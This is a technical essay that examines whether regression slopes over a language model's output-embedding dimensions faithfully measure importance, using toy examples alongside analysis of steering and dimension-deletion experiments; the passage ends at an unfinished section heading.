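# Saliency scores for embedding dimensions in language models: are regression weights faithful measures of importance?

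## What is an embedding dimension, and what would it mean for one to matter?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model stores a vector, which is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. An embedding dimension is one position in those lists, and its saliency score estimates how much that position matters to the model's predictions. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) derived such scores from the slopes of a single linear regression, and concluded from deletion tests that the slopes are faithful measures of importance. Whether they are right depends partly on the data and partly on what "important" means. The easiest way to define importance is to work through the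 last step of a prediction.

### From hidden state to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The last layer produces a vector at each position in the text, and a normalization step then rescales it. The textbook chapter *Transformers* places this step at the end of the stack, just before the prediction step. The rescaled vector is the hidden state, h. It has as many coordinates as the token vectors, and it is the only input the prediction step receives from the text.

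Prediction then takes two operations. The model multiplies h by the output embedding E, a matrix with one row per token and one column per dimension. That gives each token w a raw score, its logit:

z(w) = E[w,1]·h[1] + E[w,2]·h[2] + … + E[w,d]·h[d]

where d is the number of dimensions. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

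In a model with two dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens, the rows of E might be (1, 1) for *cat*, (1, −1) for *dog* and (−1, 0) for *yak*. If the text "The kitten grew into a" produces the hidden state (2, 1), the logit of *cat* is 1·2 + 1·1 = 3, that of *dog* is 1·2 − 1·1 = 1, and that of *yak* is −1·2 + 0·1 = −2. Raising e to these powers gives 20.09, 2.72 and 0.14, which sum to 22.94. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 87.6% for *cat*, 11.8% for *dog* and 0.6% for *yak*.

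Real output layers compute the same sum with more terms. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and, for the 31-billion-parameter model, 1.41 billion embedding parameters, or roughly 5,400 numbers per token. One embedding dimension of that model is a column of 262,000 numbers, all of which are used in every prediction.

Now set column i of E to zero and leave everything else alone. The hidden state stays as it was, because the model has already computed it by the time E comes in. One term drops out of each sum, so the logit of token w changes by exactly −E[w,i]·h[i]. No later layer can amplify the change or compensate for it, since only softmax follows. The new probabilities follow directly from the old ones:

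p′(w) = p(w)·exp(−E[w,i]·h[i]) ÷ Σ p(v)·exp(−E[v,i]·h[i])

with the sum running over all tokens v. Two consequences are easy to miss. A column can hold large numbers and still do nothing in a given context, if h[i] happens to be near zero there. And a column that holds the same number for every token never does anything at all, because it moves all logits by the same amount and softmax responds only to the differences between them.

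The rule is exact only when the coordinate is zeroed after the normalization. Zeroing it earlier would also change all the other coordinates, because the normalization rescales them. A few models also transform the logits before softmax. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on an earlier Google model family, describes a cap that replaces each final logit z with 30·tanh(z/30). This changes a logit of 3 to 2.99 and a logit of 30 to 22.8, so in those models the rule is exact only for the logit before the cap.

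Nothing so far gives a single coordinate any meaning of its own. If we rotate the toy model's axes by 45 degrees, changing the rows of E and the hidden state together, *cat* becomes (0, 1.41), *dog* becomes (1.41, 0), *yak* becomes (−0.71, −0.71) and the hidden state becomes (0.71, 2.12). The logits are still 3, 1 and −2, so the model behaves the same. But it now has a "cat dimension" and a "dog dimension", where before it had one dimension that separated common animals from a rare one and another that separated cats from dogs. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites the general result for transformers that neighboring weights can absorb any global rotation of the internal vectors, so in principle no set of axes is special. In practice, some axes do become special during training. The same paper, citing earlier work, attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, whose updates treat each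 coordinate separately.

Concepts mostly lie along directions that mix many coordinates. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built directions from pairs of antonyms such as *kind* and *cruel*. The positions of 301 words along 28 such directions had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with human ratings of those words. A high score for a single dimension would therefore mean that the coordinate contributes a lot, but would not imply that it stands for anything a person could name.

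### Tied and untied embeddings

A transformer also needs token vectors at its input, to turn text into numbers for the first layer. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, called the matrix of these vectors the input embedding and the one at the top the output embedding. They recommended tying the two, which means using one matrix for both jobs. Tying is appealing partly because it makes the model smaller. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, trained a tied model with 142 million parameters; giving its output layer a separate matrix raised the count to 181 million.

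Tying embeddings saves a smaller share of parameters as models grow, and developers tend to do it in smaller models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists tied embeddings for the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings at 8 billion. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports tying them in the 3-billion-parameter model so that they do not dominate its parameter count.

Tying complicates ablation. Zeroing a column of a tied matrix also removes that coordinate from the incoming token vectors, which alters the input to every layer and changes the hidden state itself. The rule about logits then describes only part of the effect, unless the experimenter first makes a separate copy of the matrix for the output. This affects the evidence directly, because Cho and colleagues deleted dimensions in three models, of which GPT-2 is tied and Pythia and GPT-J are not.

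The shared matrix looks more like an output embedding than an input embedding. Press and Wolf explained that each training step adjusts every row through the matrix's output role, but only the current input token's row through its input role. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, checked the resemblance using the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model. After fitting the best linear map between the matrices, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between the tied matrix and the untied model's output embedding, against 0.53 for its input embedding. (A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way.) So it makes sense to study a tied matrix as an output embedding, though deleting from it still has side effects.

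### Regression, saliency, ablation and faithfulness

Linear regression fits a formula y ≈ b + a₁x₁ + … + a_k·x_k to a set of cases, with the constant b and the slopes a₁ to a_k chosen to make the squared errors as small as possible. A slope is the change in the predicted y when its x rises by one unit and the other x's stay fixed. R² is the share of the variation in y that the formula accounts for, with 1 for a perfect fit. It flatters formulas with many terms: fifty columns of random numbers will on average "explain" about half the variation in a hundred random values of y. Adjusted R² corrects for this, with n cases and k predictors, as

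adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)·(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

which brings the random example back to about zero. In the regression that Cho and colleagues ran, the cases are tokens, the x's are the coordinates of each token's output embedding, and the size of each slope serves as that dimension's score.

The word *saliency* usually refers to something narrower. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) defines saliency methods as ones that distribute importance over the input features of a single prediction. The most basic method uses the gradient, the rate at which the prediction's score changes as a feature changes. In one of the paper's examples, three methods give different weights to the words of "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" for the same transformer's prediction of *are* as the next word. A dimension's regression slope, by contrast, is the same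 for every text.

Ablation is the direct alternative to scoring, and also the usual way to check a score. The experimenter removes a component, usually by setting it to zero, and measures how the model's behavior changes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe the input-side version, called erasure, in which deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest should change the model's decision and deleting the lowest-ranked parts should not. Erasure tests faithfulness, which they describe as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, or how convincing the interpretation is to people. They also argue against a yes-or-no verdict, since any explanation simplifies and someone can always find a case where it fails. They think it is more useful to ask whether a method is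 faithful enough for a given model and task.

The "true reasoning process" of a whole network is hard to define. It is much easier to define for the output layer, where dimension i contributes E[w,i]·h[i] to the logit for token w. Faithfulness here can mean how well a dimension's score matches the dimension's actual effect on the output, which can be checked.

Erasure tests still assume that different parts contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. Contributions to logits add up exactly, but effects on probabilities don't. In the toy example, removing dimension 1 raises the probability of *yak* after "The kitten grew into a" by 23.9 percentage points, and removing dimension 2 raises it by 0.3 points. Removing both leaves three equal logits and raises it by 32.7 points, more than the 24.2 points the separate effects add up to.

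### Three meanings of "important"

In a second context, "The puppy grew into a", the toy model's hidden state is (2, −1). The probabilities of *cat* and *dog* swap, and *yak* stays at 0.6%. The table gives the percentages for *cat*, *dog* and *yak*, in that order, with both dimensions intact and with each set to zero in turn.

| | After "kitten" | After "puppy" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
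| Both dimensions | 87.6 / 11.8 / 0.6 | 11.8 / 87.6 / 0.6 | 49.7 / 49.7 / 0.6 |
| Dimension 1 removed | 66.5 / 9.0 / 24.5 | 9.0 / 66.5 / 24.5 | 37.8 / 37.8 / 24.5 |
| Dimension 2 removed | 49.5 / 49.5 / 0.9 | 49.5 / 49.5 / 0.9 | 49.5 / 49.5 / 0.9 |

Dimension 1 is important to the model's average output because it keeps the probability of the rare word *yak* low. Without it, *yak* gets about a quarter of the probability in every context, but the model's top choice in each context stays the same.

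Dimension 2 is important in particular contexts. Without it, the model can no longer tell which animal a kitten grows into, which is all it could do in this small example. Removing it barely changes the averages, because the dimension pushes *cat* up in one context and down by the same amount in the other.

A dimension can also be important because of the information it carries. Suppose the hidden state has a third coordinate, equal to 1 if the text is a children's story and 0 otherwise, and its column in E holds 0.5 for all three tokens. Deleting the column changes no probability in any context. But a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal numbers, could recover the genre perfectly from that coordinate.

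Outside toy examples, too, a model can contain information it does not use. In a review of the probing literature, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that a successful probe shows a concept is linearly decodable, but that testing whether the model relies on it requires an intervention, such as removing the decoded direction. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes recovered three variables from models trained on nested brackets, including the nesting depth and the bracket at the top of the stack, which is due to close next. Removing the directions for depth and for a distance variable had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket destroyed it. A model can also rely on components that probes reveal little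 about. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer components that flipped the model's answer when their values were replaced with those from another image, though probes recovered little about the count from them.

At the output layer, information in the hidden state affects the next token only if E turns it into differences between logits. Other information may still matter when the hidden state is used for another purpose. Cho and colleagues warn that deleting dimensions could harm tasks such as summarizing a sentence as a vector. Google DeepMind feeds Gemma 4's last-layer activations to a small network that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation.

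The regression score's target is the averaged token probability, which is the probability a model gives a token averaged over all positions in a text sample. Cho and colleagues list as unfinished work how well those averages reflect individual predictions. In the toy example, the same kind of regression gives dimension 1 a slope of about −2.2 and dimension 2 a slope of exactly zero. These slopes describe the average column in the table well but the other two columns very badly. The example uses two contexts that cancel perfectly by design, and how far real dimensions behave like dimension 2 is an empirical question. But it shows that whether regression weights are faithful can depend on whether we mean faithful to average output, to predictions in context or to decodable information.

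## How does one regression give every dimension a score?

A dimension's score comes from how tokens' averaged probabilities depend on their vectors. Because softmax uses an exponential, taking the logarithm of these probabilities makes the relationship close to linear. Cho and colleagues first derived this linear relationship, then fitted it to four models. The derivation also gives the value that each slope should have.

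### The log-linear relation

For a token w and a context x with hidden state h(x), softmax gives the probability

p(w|x) = exp(E[w]·h(x)) ÷ Z(x)

where E[w] is the token's row of the output embedding and Z(x) is the sum of exp(E[v]·h(x)) over every token v in the vocabulary. The negative logarithm turns the division into a subtraction:

−log p(w|x) = −E[w]·h(x) + log Z(x)

So within one context, the negative log probability is an exactly linear function of the token's vector. The slopes are the coordinates of the hidden state with their signs reversed, and log Z(x) is the constant term.

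The next step is to average both sides over all the contexts in a text sample. The token's vector stays the same throughout, so the result is

mean of −log p(w|x) = −E[w]·h̄ + B

where h̄ is the mean hidden state and B is the mean of log Z(x). This is still exact. But the left side is now an average of logarithms, and the regression's target is the logarithm of an average, namely of the averaged token probability α(w). Cho and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable. Writing A for −h̄, they arrive at

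−log α(w) ≈ A·E[w] + B

A and B are the same for every token, so each token gives one equation with the same unknowns. A linear regression across the vocabulary can estimate these unknowns using only the averaged probabilities and the embedding matrix, without the hidden states.

In the toy model from the previous section, the two hidden states are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their mean is (2, 0), so the theory predicts slopes of −2 and 0. The regression gives −2.2 and 0. The extra 0.2 comes entirely from swapping the order of the logarithm and the average. *Cat* has probabilities of 87.6% and 11.8% in the two contexts, so the average of the logarithms is −1.13, while the logarithm of the average is −0.70. *Dog* has the same two values. For *yak*, which is equally probable in both contexts, the two agree. The swap therefore raises the log probabilities of *cat* and *dog* by 0.43 relative to *yak*.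 Since *cat* and *dog* are two units away from *yak* on dimension 1, the regression adds 0.43 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.2 to the size of that slope.

### When the approximations are loose

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Mathematicians call the difference the Jensen gap. If J(w) is the gap for token w, the relation becomes exact again:

−log α(w) = A·E[w] + B − J(w)

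The gap is small for a token whose probability varies little between contexts. Suppose a comma has a probability of 10% in half of all contexts and 2% in the other half. Its gap is 0.29 nats (natural-log units), or a factor of 1.3 in probability. Now suppose *Paris* has a probability of 50% in one context out of a thousand and one in a million in the rest. Its average probability is about 0.05%, nearly all of it from that one context, while its average log probability corresponds to a probability of about one in a million. The gap is 6.2 nats, or a factor of roughly 500.

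Many rare words behave like *Paris*, because their probability is concentrated in the few texts where they fit. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that low-probability tokens have widely spread probabilities, and they connect this with the way their scatter plots fan out toward the rare end. They also prove that the gap is at most (α(w) − p₀) ÷ p₀, where p₀ is the token's lowest probability in any context. This bound is reassuring for the comma, where it is 2 nats, but for *Paris* it is about 500 nats, which is too large to be informative.

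General results on the Jensen gap are consistent with this. Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg (2017), in *Bounds on the Jensen gap, and implications for mean-concentrated distributions*, derived upper and lower limits that depend on how far a variable spreads around its mean. For the two invented tokens, their formulas for the logarithm give a gap between 0.13 and 0.43 nats for the comma and between 0.66 and about 5,200 nats for *Paris*. The lower limit means that a token with widely spread probabilities always has some gap. Cho and colleagues support their claim of concentration with example distributions for individual tokens, which don't show how large the gaps are across a whole vocabulary.

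A large gap does not necessarily distort the slopes. If every token had a gap of 6 nats, the regression's constant would fall by 6 and its slopes would not change. If the gaps varied independently of the embedding, they would only add noise. The gap distorts the slopes when it rises or falls systematically along some dimension, as in the toy model.

Cho and colleagues' second approximation is that B does not depend on E[w]. This introduces no error as long as nobody edits the model, because Z(x) sums over the whole vocabulary and B is therefore one number shared by all tokens. But when someone changes a token's vector, as Cho and colleagues did in their steering experiments, that token's own term in Z(x) changes too. For a small edit, log Z(x) changes in proportion to the token's probability in that context, so the effect is negligible for a token with a probability of one in 100,000 and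 noticeable for a comma at several percent. This fits the conditions that Cho and colleagues give, a small logit for the token and a large vocabulary. The first approximation therefore tends to fail for tokens with erratic probabilities, and the second for tokens with high ones.

### From text sample to scores

Cho and colleagues first fed the model 8,192 unmodified passages from WikiDPR, a collection of Wikipedia passages prepared for research on document retrieval, and recorded the full probability distribution at every position. The passages averaged about 134 tokens, which gives roughly 1.1 million distributions. For each token w in the vocabulary, α(w) is its average probability across all of these distributions.

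The regression has one case per token in the vocabulary, one predictor per embedding dimension, and −log α(w) as the target. For GPT-2, that is about 50,000 cases and 768 predictors. A negative slope means that tokens with a higher value on that dimension tend to be more probable, other coordinates being equal. The dimension's saliency score is the absolute value of its slope.

*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) had already used averaged distributions and compared them with word frequencies in the training text. The two were close in all four sizes of GPT-2, with a KL divergence of 0.14 nats. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The regression's target therefore closely approximates how common each token is.

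The table gives the fits that Cho and colleagues report. For the last column they replaced the log probabilities with random numbers.

| Model | Parameters | Embeddings | Adjusted R² | Adjusted R², random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 137 million | tied | 0.892 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | tied | 0.893 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | untied | 0.856 | 0.001 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | untied | 0.882 | 0.000 |

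These are good fits, and overfitting cannot explain them. There are so many more tokens than dimensions that a random target would give an unadjusted R² of only about 0.015 in GPT-2 and 0.08 in GPT-J.

A linear function can fit the averaged probabilities well, with an R² of 0.89, even if its slopes are not the ones in the derivation. In the exact version of the relation, everything except the Jensen gap, J(w), is linear in the token's vector. If the output layer adds no separate bias for each token, the unexplained 11 to 14 percent must therefore come from the gap. But the regression absorbs any part of the gap that happens to be linear in the embedding, so R² can be high even when the gaps are large and the slopes differ noticeably from −h̄.

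The fit also depends little on what the model has learned. Cho and colleagues describe the relation as natural to a softmax layer with many outputs and concentrated logits. An untrained network with small random weights should satisfy it too, though its averaged probabilities would be meaningless. Training makes those averages match the corpus. When Cho and colleagues regressed token frequencies in Pythia's training text on its output embeddings at successive checkpoints, they found a good fit very early, before the parameters had visibly begun to converge.

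In a later paper, *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) regressed log token frequencies on the output embeddings of 14 models, without running any text through them. They counted the tokens in the Pile, a large public corpus, and kept the most frequent 70% of each vocabulary. R² ranged from 0.75 in Pythia-410M to 0.92 in Llama 3.1 405B. For Pythia-2.8B it was 0.79, compared with the 0.86 that Cho and colleagues obtained from the model's own averages, though the two fits also used different text and different sets of tokens. At the start of training, the fitted direction reproduced the frequencies hardly better than a uniform distribution did, but within a few hundred steps the error had fallen by an order of magnitude.

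Adding the same number to every entry of a column changes neither the predictions nor that dimension's score, because the regression's constant absorbs the shift. Liu and colleagues show that the slopes are unique provided that no column, after subtracting its mean, is a linear combination of the others. This condition held numerically in every model they studied, so two people who run the same regression on the same data will get the same scores.

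### A few large slopes

Cho and colleagues plotted the absolute slope of every dimension and found that a few were far larger than the rest. They also computed each dimension's rank correlation with the averaged probabilities, which was weak for the great majority. Unlike a slope, which is estimated with the other dimensions held fixed, this correlation ignores them.

The authors repeated the correlation analysis for the principal components of the embedding matrix, which are the mixed directions along which token vectors vary most. Nearly all the components that correlated strongly with probability were among the top ones. So frequency is one of the main ways the vectors differ, as well as something a regression can recover from them. Liu and colleagues saw the same frequency gradient in the top two components of every model they plotted, with punctuation and articles at one end and rare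 tokens at the other.

GPT-2 XL is a partial exception. Its slopes are less sparse than those of the other three models, and Cho and colleagues could not explain this difference or the sparsity in general. Yet GPT-2 XL has slightly the best fit of the four, so a model can encode averaged probability just as accurately using more coordinates. The evidence for sparsity consists of plots rather than a count of the important dimensions, and dividing dimensions into important and unimportant ones requires a separately chosen cutoff. Sparsity also depends on the axes. Rotating the embedding and the hidden state together would leave R² unchanged but could spread a few large slopes over hundreds of coordinates.

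The authors ran the deletion experiments because they reasoned that if most slopes are tiny, most dimensions contribute little to prediction and could be removed. Dimension 2 of the toy model, which has a slope of zero, shows that a tiny slope doesn't necessarily mean a small contribution.

### Saliency in one step

Cho and colleagues suggest that their scores could be the start of a new kind of saliency, for cases where a "direct one-step statistical model" links a component to the output. The link here is "one-step" because only the dot product and softmax lie between the two, whereas a neuron in an early layer acts through all the layers above it. A researcher can therefore derive the form of the relation, which is linear in this case, before fitting anything.

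Least squares has a closed-form solution, so one calculation scores every dimension, without gradients or a second network trained to predict importance. The paper contrasts this with fitting a general-purpose statistical model, which would have to learn the form of the relation from data.

A regression can always produce slopes, whatever the true relation looks like. There is reason to read them as measures of importance here because the derivation ties them to a quantity inside the model. For a component without such a derivation, they would only be correlations with extra controls. Cho and colleagues base their case for the scores mainly on the deletion tests, which check the ranking independently.

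### The slope and the mean hidden state

According to the derivation, the slope for dimension i should be −h̄[i], so its saliency score should be the absolute value of that coordinate's mean. The regression therefore seems unnecessarily indirect. Computing the averaged probabilities already requires the hidden state at every position, and averaging those vectors directly would take less computation than averaging distributions over 50,000 tokens and then fitting a line. It would also avoid the Jensen gap. Cho and colleagues do not report comparing the fitted slopes with the averaged hidden states, although that would be the most direct test of their derivation.

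Averaging is feasible. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, averaged the normalized state at the last position, before the layer's learned weights rescale it, over 512 documents of 128 tokens each for ten models. Xu used the mean for a different purpose, as a neutral value to replace part of the hidden state.

In some models, part of the mean is visible in the weights. GPT-2's final normalization ends by adding a learned bias vector, which is the same in every context. Each token's logit therefore contains a fixed term, the dot product of the token's vector with that bias (*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, 2026). Kobayashi and colleagues found that in the smallest GPT-2 this term has a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. Removing the bias raised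 the KL divergence between the model's average output and the corpus frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83. In GPT-2 XL it rose only to 0.17, so most of the frequency information in the larger model must reach the output some other way.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the same identity in the opposite direction in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. To estimate the hidden state of an "average" token, they multiply log word frequencies by the pseudo-inverse of the output embedding. This is a least-squares regression without a constant, and they interpret its coefficients as the hidden state. They omit the constant for simplicity because they say it does not affect the properties they study. It could matter for scoring individual dimensions, since without a constant the coefficients change when a column's mean shifts.

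Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the identity when they measured how far hidden states extend along their fitted direction. They predict log frequency without the minus sign, so their fitted vector should estimate h̄ itself. They scale their measure, λ, so that a hidden state equal to the fitted vector has λ = 1. If the identity held exactly, the average λ would be 1. In the toy model, the average is 2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.9.

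The absolute value of the average λ varies widely across real models. On Wikipedia passages, at positions 250 to 299, it was 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 0.86 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.44 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.06 for Llama 3.1 70B, where the average was slightly negative. Yet the regression fits the 70B model slightly better than it fits the 1B model, with an R² of 0.88 against 0.86.

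This comparison is indirect. The frequencies and hidden states come from different corpora, and λ is higher near the start of a passage, where Cho and colleagues took a larger share of their data. No λ is reported for any of their four models. Even a value of 1 would confirm only the length along one direction, and the individual coordinates could still be wrong. But differences in text seem unlikely to account for a drop from 0.98 to 0.06. It seems more likely that in large models the slopes come mostly from the Jensen gap, which would then have to grow as a token's vector moves toward the frequent end. A common word like *the* could produce this pattern if a large model gave it a high probability where it fits and almost none elsewhere. If the slopes do come mostly from the gap, the regression still describes a large model's average output correctly, but its slopes are poor estimates of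 the mean hidden state.

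## What happened when dimensions were changed or removed?

A good regression fit does not show what would happen if someone changed the embedding, so Cho and colleagues intervened on the matrix in two ways. They edited single rows to make chosen tokens more or less probable, which tests the slopes as a set. They also zeroed whole columns to find out how many dimensions a model could lose, which tests the slopes as a ranking of dimensions.

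### Steering one token's probability

Steering aims to multiply a token's averaged probability by a chosen factor r. In the fitted relation, −log α(w) ≈ A·E[w] + B, this means lowering A·E[w] by log r. Cho and colleagues divide the change among the dimensions. Each dimension i gets a weight Ω[i], the weights add up to one, and the token's new vector is

E′[w,i] = E[w,i] − log(r)·Ω[i] ÷ A[i]

To check that this works, multiply both sides by A[i] and add up over all dimensions. The slopes cancel in the last term, which leaves

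A·E′[w] = A·E[w] − log(r)·(Ω[1] + … + Ω[d]) = A·E[w] − log r

So −log α(w) falls by log r, which means α(w) grows by a factor of r. This holds for any weights that add up to one, whether they spread the change across many dimensions or put it all on one.

Doubling the probability of *yak* in the toy model requires editing dimension 1, because dimension 2 has a slope of zero. With the fitted slope of −2.2, the edit moves *yak* from −1 to −0.69 on that dimension and raises its average probability from 0.59% to 1.10%, a factor of 1.86. The derivation predicts a slope of −2, which would give a factor of 1.99. The edit acts through the hidden states, so its accuracy depends on how well the slopes match those states, especially in contexts where the token is already probable.

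Cho and colleagues make each weight proportional to |A[i]|^b × S[i]. A larger exponent b concentrates the edit more on dimensions with large slopes. If two dimensions have slopes of 2 and 1 and the same S, the first gets 67% of the weight at b = 1, 80% at b = 2 and 97% at b = 5.

The factor S is harder to interpret. It is meant to give more of the change to dimensions that correlate more strongly with probability. Cho and colleagues label it "confidence (p-value)" in the June 2024 version of the paper and "correlation significance (p-value)" in the published version. But a p-value is small when the evidence for a slope is strong, so multiplying by it would give less of the change to the dimensions with the strongest correlations. Neither version gives a conversion, such as 1 − p. The experiments probably used one, since the formula taken literally would put most of the change on dimensions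 with tiny slopes, where dividing by A[i] makes the edit enormous.

### How accurate the steering was

Cho and colleagues steered ten randomly chosen tokens in GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with target factors of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in both directions. Their scale error is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the target factor r and the measured factor, so an error of 0.69 means the result was off by a factor of two. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average error of 1.10, the average absolute value of log r over the 15 targets.

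They estimated the slopes on their sample of Wikipedia passages. The table gives the errors on those passages, on 8,192 other Wikipedia passages, and on 2,048 samples from BookCorpus, a collection of books.

| Edit | Same passages | Other Wikipedia | BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| GPT-2, random slopes | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| GPT-2, shuffled slopes | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
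| GPT-2, fitted slopes | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL, fitted slopes | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-J, fitted slopes | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

On the original passages, edits typically missed by a factor of 1.2 in GPT-2, 1.4 in GPT-J and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 3.0 when nothing was changed. Individual edits varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.30 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for GPT-2 XL. The authors could not explain why the method worked better on GPT-J than on GPT-2 XL.

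The shuffled slopes have the same sizes as the fitted ones but are assigned to the wrong dimensions, and they did slightly worse than no edit. So the accuracy in GPT-2 depends on matching each slope to its own dimension. Two passages were enough to fit slopes that steered GPT-2 precisely.

Putting the whole change on the top dimension failed. In GPT-2, the error rose to 1.21, and the disturbance to other tokens' probabilities was about 1,000 times larger than at b = 2. Cho and colleagues observed that such edits tend to produce a larger factor than intended. They suggest that the edit makes the token's vector too long, which by itself raises the token's probability.

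Variation between contexts could produce the same overshoot. Suppose the top coordinate of the hidden state is zero in half of all contexts and twice its mean in the other half. An edit meant to make a rare token 20 times as probable then leaves its probability unchanged in the first half and multiplies it by about 400 in the second. If the token was equally probable in both halves before the edit, its average probability rises by a factor of about 200. An edit meant to divide the probability by 20 would only roughly halve the average, so the token again ends up too probable. Spreading the change over many dimensions lets these fluctuations partly cancel.

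Cho and colleagues conclude that steering demonstrates causality, not just covariance. That seems right for the slopes as a set, at least in GPT-2, because moving a token along the fitted direction changes its averaged probability by roughly the predicted amount. But steering provides little evidence of how much each dimension matters. Settings of b = 1, 2 and 5 distribute the change across dimensions very differently, yet they gave similar errors of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.17.

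The small side effects give less support than they seem to for the authors' view that the encoding of probability is "orthogonal" to any encoding of meaning. In an untied model, editing one row of the output matrix scales the probabilities of all other tokens in a given context by a common factor, so their proportions cannot change. In tied GPT-2, the edit also changes the token's input vector, and the side effects were still tiny. However, random edits disturbed the other tokens even less than the fitted edits did.

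### Deleting dimensions in two orders

For the removal test, Cho and colleagues scored every dimension of GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J by its absolute slope. They then set growing numbers of columns to zero, starting with the lowest-scoring. As a control, they repeated the test starting with the highest-scoring.

When the authors removed dimensions in ascending order, their two measures of damage worsened only slightly until about half the dimensions were gone. They required a MAUVE score above 0.80 and concluded that a model can lose 30 to 40% of its dimensions without significant harm. That is about 230 to 310 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 1,230 to 1,640 of GPT-J's 4,096. When they removed dimensions in descending order, both measures worsened sharply from the start.

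Cho and colleagues concluded from this contrast that the regression weights are "faithful importance metrics". They also suggested using the deletions to speed up text generation. In their abstract they made a stronger claim, inferring from the sparse slopes that many dimensions "do not contribute" to language modeling. A MAUVE score of 0.80 does not establish that, since it is compatible with a real change in the model's output.

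### Measuring the damage

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a score of the same name for comparing machine-written text with human text. The software runs each text through GPT-2 large and keeps the final hidden state as a summary. It then groups the summaries into clusters and uses KL divergences to compare how the two collections are spread across them. A score near 1 means they are spread in much the same way.

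Cho and colleagues used MAUVE to compare text generated by a model before and after pruning. Both versions continued the first two words of 512 BookCorpus samples. Because two words hardly constrain what follows, the score measures whether the pruned model writes the same general kind of text as the original, not whether it still predicts the right word when the context strongly constrains it.

The sample is also small. Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand texts per collection, because scores from smaller samples are noisier and too high. Hugging Face, which distributes a version of the metric, advises at least 1,000 texts and repeated runs with different random seeds. The 0.80 limit is also a problem, because Pillutla and colleagues consider absolute scores less meaningful than comparisons made under identical settings. The contrast between the two removal orders is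 such a comparison, so it is more reliable than the 30 to 40% figure.

The published numbers are not enough to judge how bad 0.80 is. Cho and colleagues list the unedited model at exactly 1.00 with no spread, so we can't tell how two independent sets of text from the same model would compare. In the steering experiment, editing a single token in GPT-2 gave 0.96 whether the slopes were fitted, shuffled or random.

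The second measure was the KL divergence between the original and the pruned model's output on BookCorpus. Cho and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all contexts first and then compared the two averages. Averaging hides any damage that cancels between contexts. The toy model shows how much this can matter, with KL in nats:

| Dimension removed | Regression score | KL between averages | KL in each context |
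|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.33 |

Removing dimension 2 does more damage in each context than removing dimension 1, but the KL between the averages is about 500 times smaller than the KL in each context. Removing dimensions in ascending order of saliency would delete dimension 2 first, and the averaged measure would show almost no harm.

The KL between two averaged distributions can never exceed the average of the KLs in each context, so the flat curve in ascending order is a lower limit on the damage. The curve is also based on averaged probability, which is what the regression predicts, so some agreement between score and test was likely from the start. MAUVE is more independent, because a model that ignores its context would soon write incoherent text, so it is the better evidence despite the small sample.

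### The shared matrix in GPT-2

Cho and colleagues note that both measures held up reasonably well even in GPT-2, where each deletion also affects the input embedding. This makes the ascending result somewhat more impressive, since the low-scoring coordinates were dispensable at both the input and the output.

The descending result in GPT-2 is harder to interpret because some or all of the collapse could come from damage to the input. Token frequency also affects the shared matrix. In OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, Lopardo and colleagues found that vectors in an untied input embedding had lengths close to their initial values. In the tied matrix, as in an untied output embedding, vector length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined. Deleting a high-scoring coordinate from a tied matrix may therefore also remove frequency information that the first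 layer has learned to use.

The untied models, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J, showed the same contrast between the two orders, so tying cannot be the whole explanation.

### Missing controls

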